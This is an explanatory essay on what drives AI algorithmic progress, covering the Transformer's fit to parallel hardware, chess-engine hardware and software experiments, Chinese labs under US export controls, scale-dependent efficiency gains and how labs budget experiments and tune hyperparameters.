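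### The Transformer and parallel hardware

In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues explained why they designed the Transformer, the network behind today's leading language models, to replace *recurrent* networks, which read a text one token at a time. A recurrent network's state after each token depends on its state after the previous one, so a 50-token sentence takes 50 consecutive steps, leaving much of a graphics processor's capacity for parallel work idle.

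The Transformer uses *self-attention* instead. It compares every token with every other token at the same time, and the results determine how strongly each token influences the others. Vaswani and colleagues compared the two kinds of layer on three measures. The entries leave out constant factors, n is the number of tokens, and d is how many numbers represent each token.

| Measure | Self-attention | Recurrent |
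|---|---|---|
| Operations per layer | n² × d | n × d² |
| Steps that have to follow one another | 1 | n |
| Longest path between two tokens | 1 | n |

Vaswani and colleagues used d = 512 in their basic Transformer model. For a 50-token sentence, self-attention then needs about 1.3 million operations and a recurrent layer about 13 million. For a 5,000-token text, self-attention needs about ten times as many operations as the recurrent layer, but it can do them all at once, while the recurrent layer has to take 5,000 steps in a row. On long texts, the Transformer therefore uses more computing to save time, which makes sense only on parallel hardware. Vaswani and colleagues also chose their formula for comparing tokens partly because it could run on highly optimised matrix multiplication code.

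"Attention Is All You Need" also gives a reason for using self-attention that doesn't depend on hardware. Self-attention creates short paths between tokens, which make it easier for a network to learn how distant words relate.

The Transformer also differs from the learning program in the example because it was better straight away. On a standard test of English-to-German translation, the basic model scored 27.3. The best earlier system, which combined several networks, scored 26.4 and took about 23 times as much compute to train. Researchers later found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but nobody had to wait for cheaper computing to benefit from it. Parallel hardware led its inventors to a design that also raised algorithmic efficiency (A) at the scales used in 2017.

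### Old and new chess engines

Researchers can use chess to measure how far software has adapted to the computers of its time. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, written after a discussion with Shulman, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2021) divided progress in chess programs ("engines") into better software, bigger computers, and software better suited to bigger computers. He offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that would separate the three.

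The experiment needs two engines and two machines, which makes four combinations:

- The old engine on the old machine gives the starting point.
- The old engine on the new machine shows what faster hardware adds by itself.
- The new engine on the old machine shows what better software would have added without faster hardware.
- The new engine on the new machine shows the total gain. If this exceeds the two separate gains added together, the difference comes from software that suits bigger machines.

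A LessWrong contributor who writes as hippke tested most of this. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke ran Rebel 6, a strong engine of the 1990s, on a modern machine. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke repeatedly halved the compute available to Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016. Together the tests give these Elo ratings:

| Engine | Old machine (90,000 positions per move) | New machine (17.5 million) | Gain from hardware |
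|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2,415 | 2,689 | 274 |
| Stockfish 8 | about 2,870 | 3,302 | about 430 |
| Gain from software | about 455 | 613 | |

The 2,870 figure is interpolated between two measured points. Faster hardware alone adds 274 points and better software alone adds about 455, or about 729 together. The total gain is 887, which leaves about 160 points for adaptation to bigger machines.

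That remainder is too uncertain to rely on. The Stockfish 8 ratings come from matches between faster and slower copies of the same engine, and such matches exaggerate differences. The Stockfish team's tests gave a gap of 631 points between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, while a rating list with many engines gave 379. An exaggeration of that size could account for all 160 points. The figure of 90,000 positions per move also looks too low. In hippke's benchmarks, Stockfish 8 examines 6,200 positions a second on a slightly slower Pentium, or more than a million in the three minutes per move that were normal in tournaments. With a million positions per move, Stockfish 8 would rate about 3,200 on the old machine, and the estimate for adaptation would become negative.

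Christiano preferred to compare how much compute each engine needs to match the other, and hippke did this for two versions of Stockfish. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. In the opposite test, Stockfish 13 needed about a thirtieth of the compute to match Stockfish 3. The newer version's advantage hardly changed at the lower level of play, where it would have shrunk if that version had been designed mainly for bigger machines. This evidence is limited because good home computers became only eight times faster in those years and the second test had ten games.

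The advantage of new software over old is much clearer. When Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 played 1,911 games on the same modern machine, Rebel drew 18 and won none. In another test, Stockfish 13 matched Rebel while examining one position for every 800 Rebel examined. Hardware's share of the progress depends on the period, because each doubling of compute adds fewer rating points than the last. By hippke's estimate, hardware accounts for about half of the gain over 10 years and less than a quarter over 25.

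One chess engine, Leela, does resemble the learning program in the example. It is built around a neural network, and in the discussion of Christiano's proposal, hippke reported that it gains slightly more from extra compute than traditional engines do but plays worse than they do when compute is scarce. Stockfish, the leading traditional engine, has also used a neural network to evaluate positions since version 12.

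### When computing is scarce

Conversely, scarce compute gives people a reason to invent methods that save it. US export controls come close to an experiment on this. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), the United States limited China's access to the most advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version made to comply with US export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains how this affected the model. Nvidia had cut the speed of the links between chips in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek had designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips, but policy and regulatory constraints limited it to just over 2,000.

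V3 is a *mixture of experts*, a large network divided into many smaller ones (the "experts"), of which only a few process each token. In the layout that Zhao and colleagues describe, each token goes to 8 of 256 experts spread over eight servers. Links between servers are about four times slower than links inside one, and a token whose experts are on eight different servers crosses the slow links eight times. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts on at most four servers. The token then crosses the slow links at most four times, which halves the worst-case traffic between servers, and the faster internal links carry it to the right experts. The limit also restricts which combinations of experts the model can use.

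DeepSeek's other savings would be useful on any chip. V3 has 671 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) but, as a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 37 billion for each token. Training it takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters. V3 also compresses what it stores about earlier text to 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama. Export controls can't fully explain these choices, because anyone with a large computing bill has a reason to reduce it. Google researchers had already built a mixture-of-experts translation model by 2017, when "Attention Is All You Need" included it in a comparison.

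DeepSeek dropped its workaround for slow links after one generation but kept the more general savings. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company removed the limit on servers and reorganised how it divides work between chips. It kept the mixture of experts and went further with compression. With a million tokens of text, the larger V4 model needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the stored data that its predecessor V3.2 needed. DeepSeek presents these savings as a way to make longer reasoning practical, so it expects to use some of the saved compute for more inference.

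The industry analysts Azhar and Petrovic visited 14 Chinese laboratories and tried to estimate how much the country's laboratories as a whole have gained from such methods. Huxiu published their account in Chinese as *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026). The analysts put China's deployable AI compute at an eighth of the American total. The usual scaling laws, which predict performance from compute, would have put Chinese models more than two years behind American ones, but the gap was six to eight months. They concluded that the laboratories got four to seven times as much capability from each unit of compute as those laws predict.

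Scarcity probably explains only part of this. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on the outputs of American models, though analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said this was not the only explanation. The companies may also have had more compute than official figures suggest. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. Training on American models' outputs and using uncounted chips would each make the laboratories look more efficient than they are. Azhar and Petrovic also describe Chinese laboratories sharing their methods openly, which would spread improvements quickly even if chips were plentiful.

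Scarcity has not led to enough invention to make up for the missing compute either. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was about three to six months behind the best models in reasoning. On 16 November 2026 the United States barred overseas data centres from using advanced chips to provide computing power to Chinese companies. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) reports that DeepSeek cut off long conversations for users who don't pay in the same month. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap with the best models at up to nine months. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), a study of compute caps, predicts that export controls will have little effect on the rate of algorithmic progress. But a laboratory can keep finding better algorithms and still fall behind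 because it has less compute to run them on.

Some of the effort to cope with scarce computing goes into hardware instead of AI software. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expect tighter US chip controls to strengthen China's incentive to develop its own chips. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. Much of that work may go into replacing products the companies could previously buy, so it could add little to what the world can do.

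### Faster progress or a change of direction

People invent methods whether computing is cheap or expensive, so cheap computing might only change which methods they invent. In the early models of induced innovation that Acemoglu reviews, a firm can improve the productivity of one factor of production faster only by improving that of the other more slowly. Under that assumption, a fall in the price of computing moves research effort from one kind of method to another without making researchers more productive.

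A change of direction can waste earlier work. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1969 that improving one technique usually helps similar techniques but not very different ones. For example, a better tractor does little for a farm that has no tractors. Decades of work on hand-built feature detectors likewise contributed little to networks that learn their own features.

Cheap computing speeds up progress if it brings more people and money into research, makes new ideas usable, or both. It may attract people and money because a more efficient algorithm is worth more to a company with a larger computing bill. A 10% saving is worth $100,000 a year to a company that spends $1 million a year on computing, and $1 billion to one that spends $10 billion. Cheap computing may also let researchers use ideas that earlier researchers could not, which would help most where the older kind of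 idea is running out.

The spending on AI research makes the first effect very likely. The Transformer supports the second effect, because it was designed for parallel hardware and beat older designs even with much less compute. The chess results give the second effect little support, since newer engines are far better at every scale tested and show no reliable sign of being adapted to bigger machines. Cunningham and colleagues observe that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute. This is consistent with cheap computing speeding up progress, but the two have grown together for so long that the history alone is not enough to determine how much one caused the other.

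## Algorithmic gains that grow with the scale of training

The effects of computing and algorithms are hard to separate, partly because some algorithmic improvements give larger gains at larger scales of training. If a laboratory adopted such a method and then kept buying chips, its algorithmic efficiency (A) would rise every year, even if its researchers had no further ideas.

### Measuring a gain at different scales

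To find a method's compute-equivalent gain, researchers train models with the old method and the new one, and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same *loss*, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next token. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) point out that one such comparison gives the gain at only one scale. They define a *compute-equivalent gain function*, which gives the gain for every amount of compute.

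Loss never reaches zero, because no model can predict every word of a text. The part that better training can remove is the *reducible error*, which usually falls as a power of training compute. For an older and a newer method:

older method's error = k1 × C1^(−a1)

newer method's error = k2 × C2^(−a2)

C1 and C2 are the amounts of compute, and k1 and k2 are constants. The larger a is, the faster the error falls as compute grows. The two methods do equally well when:

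C1 = (k1/k2)^(1/a1) × C2^(a2/a1)

Dividing both sides by C2 gives the newer method's gain:

gain = C1/C2 = (k1/k2)^(1/a1) × C2^((a2/a1) − 1)

If a1 and a2 are equal, the last exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If a2 is larger, the gain grows with compute. Suppose a1 is 0.06, a2 is 0.09, and the methods are equally good at 10^16 FLOP. The exponent is then 0.5, so a hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by ten.

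| Newer method's compute (FLOP) | Older method's compute for the same error | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 10^13 | 0.1 |
| 10^16 | 10^16 | 1 |
| 10^18 | 10^19 | 10 |
| 10^20 | 10^22 | 100 |
| 10^22 | 10^25 | 1,000 |

Like the learning program in the earlier example, the newer method looks worse to a researcher with a small computer.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

Most estimates of algorithmic progress ignore the possibility that gains grow with the scale of training. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a scaling law to results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. In this law, a year of better algorithms has the same effect as increasing a model's size and data by percentages that don't depend on its scale. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly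 5 to 14 months.

Extending this trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold, though Gundlach and colleagues date the same figure from 2012. Ho and colleagues called the extrapolation naive. They had not seen a gain that large in their data, and they warned that the extrapolation ignored scale dependence, since older networks can be more efficient than Transformers at small scales.

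Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, found a different problem. Leaving out model size, the fitted law has this form, where D is the amount of training data:

error = B × D^(−β) × e^(−b × years)

The yearly growth in data efficiency is b/β. The formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms in any given year. But a laboratory with better algorithms may choose to use less data because it can still beat its rivals. The fit then underestimates how much data helps, which makes β too small and the estimated rate of progress too high. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. Whitfill therefore suggested that they had overstated the rate of progress about ninefold.

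The correction applies to the growth rate, so its effect compounds. If it held for the whole estimate, the 22,000-fold gain over nine years would shrink to about threefold. Whitfill presented the correction as a first pass, since the two values of β could differ for other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attributed their low value to the scale of the models in their data. The bias could also run the other way if laboratories with better algorithms tend to have more data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of the bias.

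In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of the study he had led. The post also gives a wider 95% interval, based on updated data, for the 2024 estimate: 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the measured rate of algorithmic progress in image recognition depends heavily on the accuracy level chosen. The compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while that for 88% accuracy halved every 0.67 months. Methods that help most at large scale would produce this pattern, but noise in the results of a few top models could also produce it.

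### Rebuilding the gain from its parts

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They began with *ablations*, in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced its components with older versions one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

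Most of the changes had small effects. Using an older activation function, the formula that determines each unit's output, raised the compute needed by 17%. An older way of encoding word order raised it by 44%, and an older arrangement of the steps that keep the network's numbers in a stable range raised it by 87%. Changing the schedule that sets the size of the training adjustments made less than 5% difference. Together, all the innovations the researchers tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Based on other publications, they estimated that untested innovations would add less than another tenfold, for a total below 100-fold.

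Multiplying even these figures together overstates the gains. By that method, putting back four older components together should have raised the compute needed 3.55-fold, but the increase was only 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in a Model T.

They then compared Transformers with LSTM (long short-term memory) networks, the leading kind of recurrent network before 2017, at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss of 4.4. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so:

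(0.093/0.067) − 1 ≈ 0.39

Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its gain over the LSTM by about 2.4. A Transformer with the four older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's. Gundlach and colleagues treat the improvements made since 2017 as independent of scale. But if it persisted, even this small difference would double the gain from those improvements as compute increased ten-millionfold.

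Gundlach and colleagues found one other change whose gain depends strongly on scale, a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into model size. The later Chinchilla rule recommends increasing size and data at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues assumed the formula behind the Chinchilla rule is correct and calculated how much compute Kaplan's rule wasted. By their equation, the waste is negligible at 10^19 FLOP, but switching to the Chinchilla rule gives a gain of about 3.4-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 7-fold at 10^23.

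The paper's first version put the total gain by 2023 at 6,930-fold, and a later revision lowered it to 3,360-fold. The revised total breaks down as follows:

| Change | Gain by 2023 | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, using Kaplan's rule | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else | about 2.6-fold | 12% |
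| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the reconstructed gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The reconstructed total is still about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or many small innovations could account for the difference, or the estimate could be too high.

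### Progress compared with what?

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method researchers use for comparison. If a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer design with more compute every year, the design's gain over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year. Gundlach and colleagues assume that its gain over a Transformer without the mixture of experts stays at twofold, so the measured progress against that Transformer is zero.

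The developer has invented nothing in either case. One past invention can therefore make algorithmic efficiency seem to grow exponentially for years, even if researchers find no better methods. A then varies between models, whereas in the formula capability = g(A × T) it is a single number that applies to all of them.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the first version's figures to estimate how much efficiency would have improved without growth in compute. At the compute actually available, the gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400-fold, or a doubling about every seven months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold, or a doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers, so progress since then would have been far slower.

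Cheap computing therefore played a large role in past progress, but much of the measured gain came from using existing inventions at a larger scale. The hardware argument depends on researchers finding new inventions faster, which these gains do not require.

### How far the experiments reach

Algorithmic gains clearly depend on scale within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, but that range is far below the scale of leading models. None of their models had more than 30 million parameters. Epoch AI notes that the study's LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, while its conclusions extend to 10^23 FLOP, a million times more.

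A small error in the exponents greatly changes the result when they are extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the performance at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The total gain by 2023 then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, but the range includes the original 22,000-fold figure.

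The historical baseline is also uncertain. Developers then usually trained LSTMs on small datasets with *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to keep it from memorising the data. Gundlach and colleagues trained theirs on web text without dropout, which improved the loss of one model from 6.5 to 5.9. They found little research on how best to enlarge LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. Nobody knows what developers would have built by 2023 without the Transformer, so a plain LSTM trained with 2023 levels of compute is a somewhat artificial comparison. Similarly, the gain from the Chinchilla rule depends on the assumption that developers had followed Kaplan's rule closely.

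Gundlach and colleagues also cite studies with conflicting results on whether a network's design affects the exponent. One, on speech, found that Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs. Another compared several designs, including a mixture of LSTM and Transformer, and found little difference in how they improved with more data.

Forethought argues that the paper may understate scale dependence because it treats mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain. One later study estimated a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and another estimated a 20-fold gain at 10^20. The estimates differ, but both studies found that the gain grows with compute. Other improvements shrink with scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped at small scales but became useless or harmful with enough compute.

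### Rival estimates

Gundlach and colleagues did not test better data or *post-training*, the further training that turns a text predictor into, for example, an assistant that can reason through problems. Ho thinks both scale dependence and better data matter. In the Epoch AI post, he notes that AI capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

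The essay *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a test of how much data contributed. Researchers trained models with each year's publicly known methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better methods a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, less than the 44-fold expected if the separate gains had multiplied. The test started from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it leaves out the switch to that architecture, the change that matters most in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. It also cannot detect gains that appear only in larger models.

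The table compares estimates of yearly progress. The figure for Gundlach and colleagues is the revised total spread evenly over 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one measure of capability, and the table gives its main estimate as Epoch AI reports it.

| Source | Gain per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 1.57-fold | Experiments up to 10^19 FLOP |
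| Gundlach and colleagues | About 2.1-fold | Small experiments extended to the largest models |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold (1.5 to 64) | Fit to past language models |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold (2 to 50) | Fit to benchmark scores |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (2 to 50) | Ho's best guess, including post-training |

The estimates cover different periods and count different improvements, so they conflict less than they seem to. But more data of the same kind may not settle how much of the progress depends on scale. The Rosetta Stone study had too few older models spread over a wide range of compute to examine this, and in most historical data, compute grows as algorithms improve.

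The 700-fold cut in the time needed to match GPT-2 is evidence against the idea that little has improved at a fixed level since the Transformer. However, software that makes better use of a chip can shorten a training run without reducing the number of operations (FLOP), and Gundlach and colleagues would not count that as a gain.

### If training compute stopped growing

Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme model to show what scale dependence could mean for the future. Researchers usually assume that capability is proportional to A × T, where T is training compute, and estimate A by dividing capability by T. The alternative is:

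capability = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them.

| A | T | Capability if it equals A × T | Capability if it equals min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the third row, a tenfold improvement in algorithms adds nothing because compute has not grown. Capability cannot rise above T², even if automated research suddenly produces much better algorithms. In the fourth row, compute also grows tenfold, and capability rises a hundredfold. Someone using the usual formula would attribute a factor of ten to new algorithms, although A did not change between the two rows.

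Many forecasts combine compute and algorithms into a single quantity called effective compute. One example is *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation could affect the economy. Epoch AI acknowledges in the documentation that this approach leaves out how algorithmic improvements vary with scale. If much of past progress depended on scale, such a model could overestimate progress after compute stops growing.

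Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence against the usual formula conclusive. The measured gain rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold, which is enough to reject a constant gain but does not support a model as strict as min(A, T). The Transformer was already better than the LSTM at the smallest scales compared, so its invention would have helped even if compute had never grown. Under the power-law formula, if compute stops growing, an existing method's gain stops growing too, but new methods can still work better at the current scale.

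Cunningham and colleagues also offer a different explanation of the evidence. Growing compute may have led researchers to find methods that work best at large scale, which would be another case of directed technical change. They also could not have tested such methods with little compute. If compute stopped growing for a long time, researchers might look instead for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. An AI system told to improve itself with a fixed amount of compute might do the same. Slow past progress at small scales would then be a poor guide to what is possible.

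Ho doubts that large gains at fixed compute are easy to find, because someone would probably have found them already. That argument is weaker if the best-funded laboratories were not looking. But universities and small companies have had tight computing budgets for years, which gave them good reason to look, so the argument is still somewhat persuasive. The faster training of GPT-2-level models suggests that large savings are possible for a fixed performance target, at least in training time.

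Forethought gives another reason why fixed compute might slow discovery, whatever methods researchers explore. A new method has to beat an older one that people have spent years tuning, and a small advantage is easy to miss. At the smallest scale that Gundlach and colleagues compared, a Transformer built so badly that it needed ten times the usual compute would have performed worse than an LSTM. At the scale of today's models, the same Transformer would beat the LSTM by so much that researchers would almost certainly notice.

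## More experiments on algorithms and their settings

Researchers can rarely predict whether a change to a training method will help, so they train models with and without it and compare the results. This uses experimental compute (E). Cheap computing lets them run more of these comparisons and use larger models, which are a better guide to the model they plan to build.

### From a proposal to a new baseline

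Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the whole process for a recent language model. Beam is a mixture of experts with 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for each token. Before training it, Reflection AI tested changes on a *scaling ladder*, a series of smaller models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. The process runs roughly as follows:

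1. A researcher proposes a change to the design, the data, the training settings or the number format.
2. The team trains models with the change on several rungs of the ladder.
3. A scaling law fitted to the unchanged models (the *baseline*) gives the compute that the baseline would have needed to reach the same loss.
4. The team accepts the change if it saves compute on every rung without making training unstable or lowering test scores.
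5. From time to time, the team bundles many proposals and trains the next larger model with all of them. If the result agrees with the prediction, the bundle becomes the new baseline.

The lower rungs are cheap because training costs rise with the square of model size. A training run takes about this many operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

In its trials, Reflection AI used the same number of tokens per parameter at every model size, so a model half as large trained on half as many tokens and took a quarter as much computing. If Beam's *pretraining*, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, used the same ratio, a trial with 300 million parameters took about 1/6,000 as much computing as Beam's pretraining, and one with 6 billion took about 1/15 as much.

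The third step gives the compute-equivalent gain, which is hard to measure because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.093 for the Transformer, so cutting the reducible error by 1% is equivalent to using 11% more compute, and a 5% gain in compute cuts that error by less than half a percent. Two runs of the same method can differ by that much because they start from different random numbers. Reflection AI therefore ignored compute gains and losses smaller than 5%.

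A laboratory with more compute can repeat each trial and average the results. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting an effect a fifth as large takes about 25 times as many runs. The extra runs can be worthwhile because small improvements add up. Ten improvements of 4% each would together give a 1.48-fold gain if they did not interfere with one another, yet all ten would fall below Reflection AI's threshold. In practice, improvements often do interfere, and the bundled runs help researchers discover this early.

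Larger trials use more compute but are more informative. Reflection AI learned little from models with fewer than 500 million active parameters, and a trial with 6 billion uses as much compute as 144 trials with 500 million. Reflection AI also had to reproduce the final run's shortage of data in the smaller trials. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens but had only 13.7 trillion unique tokens, so it saw many texts more than once. A small model with a short training run would see almost everything for the first time, which would make small, high-quality datasets look better than they are. Reflection AI therefore cut the data available at each trial size in proportion to the length of the run.

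Beam reached the loss the ladder had predicted. This is good evidence that small trials can forecast the result of a finished recipe, at least when the company can afford rungs within a factor of 15 of the final run.

### Tuning the settings

A comparison of two methods is fair only if both have suitable settings. The two most important settings are usually the *learning rate*, which controls how much the parameters change at each training step, and the *batch size*, the amount of text the model processes between changes.

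In a *grid search*, researchers choose a few values for each setting and try every combination. With four values per setting, two settings take 16 runs and five take 1,024. In a *random search*, they draw each combination at random. If they are tuning the learning rate and one other setting, 16 random runs let them try 16 different learning rates, while a four-by-four grid covers only four. Random search therefore finds a good learning rate more easily when the other setting hardly matters.

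*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard test for new network designs, which shows how quickly tuning increases the compute needed. The test compares each design with a baseline at five compute budgets, from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, with three levels of tuning. The totals in the table follow from the number of runs at each budget.

| Tuning of the new design | Runs | Compute (FLOP) |
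|---|---|---|
| Reuse the baseline's settings | 5 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| Try four to six model sizes at each budget | 20–30 | 5.8–8.6 × 10^20 |
| Also try a four-by-four grid of learning rates and batch sizes for each model | 320–480 | 0.9–1.4 × 10^22 |

The cheapest test would cost about $300, and the most thorough one $20,000 to $30,000, on Nvidia H100 chips that cost $2 an hour and run at a quarter of their peak speed. The cheapest test works well for a design that resembles the baseline. An unusual design may need quite different settings, in which case the cheapest test will make it look worse than it is. Researchers with little compute are therefore more likely to reject unusual ideas that would have worked.

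After the first phase, Wang and colleagues train models with a billion parameters on about 150 billion tokens to check that the gain lasts. They compare only finished runs, because a design that is behind can overtake its rival near the end of training, when the learning rate usually falls. Stopping weaker-looking runs early would save compute, but it would sometimes discard the better design.

Small models need the most careful tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters using randomly chosen settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings gave a loss within 0.1 bits per character of the best, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A 90% chance of finding such a setting would therefore take 28 independent random tries with the smaller model and seven with the larger one.

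Fitting a scaling law requires settings much closer to the best. When Lourie and colleagues tried 4 settings at each model size, they saw no regular relation between compute and loss, and 16 were too few for a reliable fit. Trying 64 gave a clear but imprecise relation, and 256 gave an accurate one. Testing too few settings may explain why other researchers had concluded that scaling laws are unreliable for small models.

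This kind of search is still practical because the models are so small. One run with a billion parameters takes as much computing as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 with 4 million. Lourie and colleagues fit their laws using four model sizes, from 4 million to 34 million parameters. Trying 256 settings at each of those sizes takes about a third as much computing as a single billion-parameter run.

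### How many trials a budget buys

The number of trials depends on the budget and the cost of each one:

number of trials = experimental compute / compute per trial

If a laboratory's experimental compute triples every year, but the compute needed for each trial quadruples to keep pace with final training runs, the number of trials it can run falls by a quarter each year. A laboratory that could run 1,000 trials in one year could run 750 the next, 422 after three years and 237 after five, although it would by then have 243 times as much experimental compute.

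In practice, companies' compute and the training compute of leading models are growing at similar rates, so the number of trials companies can run at a scale that keeps pace with those models could rise or fall. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. If a dollar also buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, as in the older price trend, their compute is growing about 4.2-fold and 5.6-fold. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the compute per trial grew at that rate, OpenAI would run 16% fewer trials each year and Anthropic 12% more. These figures are rough because both companies' spending includes computing used to serve customers.

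The assumption that trials must keep pace matters more than the exact growth rates. Let s be the percentage by which a useful trial has to grow when final training runs grow by 1%. In the example with tripling budgets and quadrupling training runs, the yearly change in the number of trials is:

3 / 4^s

If s is 1, the number of trials falls by a quarter each year. If s is about 0.79, the number holds steady. If s is 0.5, trials double in size each year and their number rises by half. If s is 0, trials stay the same size and their number triples. Researchers can try to estimate s statistically from the history of AI research, but its value also depends on how much they can learn from small models.

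OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers are running more experiments. The Rundown AI notes that the number per experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. AI agents that write code probably contributed, but researchers also had more compute, so the effect of each is unclear. An hour-long trial also counts the same as a month-long one, so the number of large trials could have fallen while the total rose.

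### Learning more from small trials

A laboratory can keep s low by tuning small models thoroughly and carrying the results over to large ones. Lourie and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One rewrites the settings so that their best values are the same at every size. The other fits a formula that predicts how the best values change. Reflection AI used a formula of this form:

learning rate = c × parameters^(−a) × tokens^(−0.32) × (batch size)^0.5

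Training on twice as many tokens lowers the best learning rate by about 20%, and a batch four times as large doubles it. Reflection AI took the exponents for these two relationships from other research and used many smaller-scale runs to find the parameters c and a. It could then calculate the learning rate for Beam without searching for it at full scale.

The predictions aren't exact. At a billion parameters, Wang and colleagues found that the best settings differed from the predicted ones, so they searched again, starting from the predictions. Such errors matter less in larger models, because a wider range of settings works well. The research therefore takes the least computing if most of the search is on small models.

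Predicting loss is harder than predicting settings. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models with 14 million and 30 million parameters and used it to predict the losses of models with 60 million to 600 million. The typical error was about 8%. That is accurate enough to help plan how much data to collect, but two methods can differ by 5% in compute when their losses differ by less than half a percent. Some of the error would cancel out when comparing the methods, but not necessarily enough to detect a difference that small.

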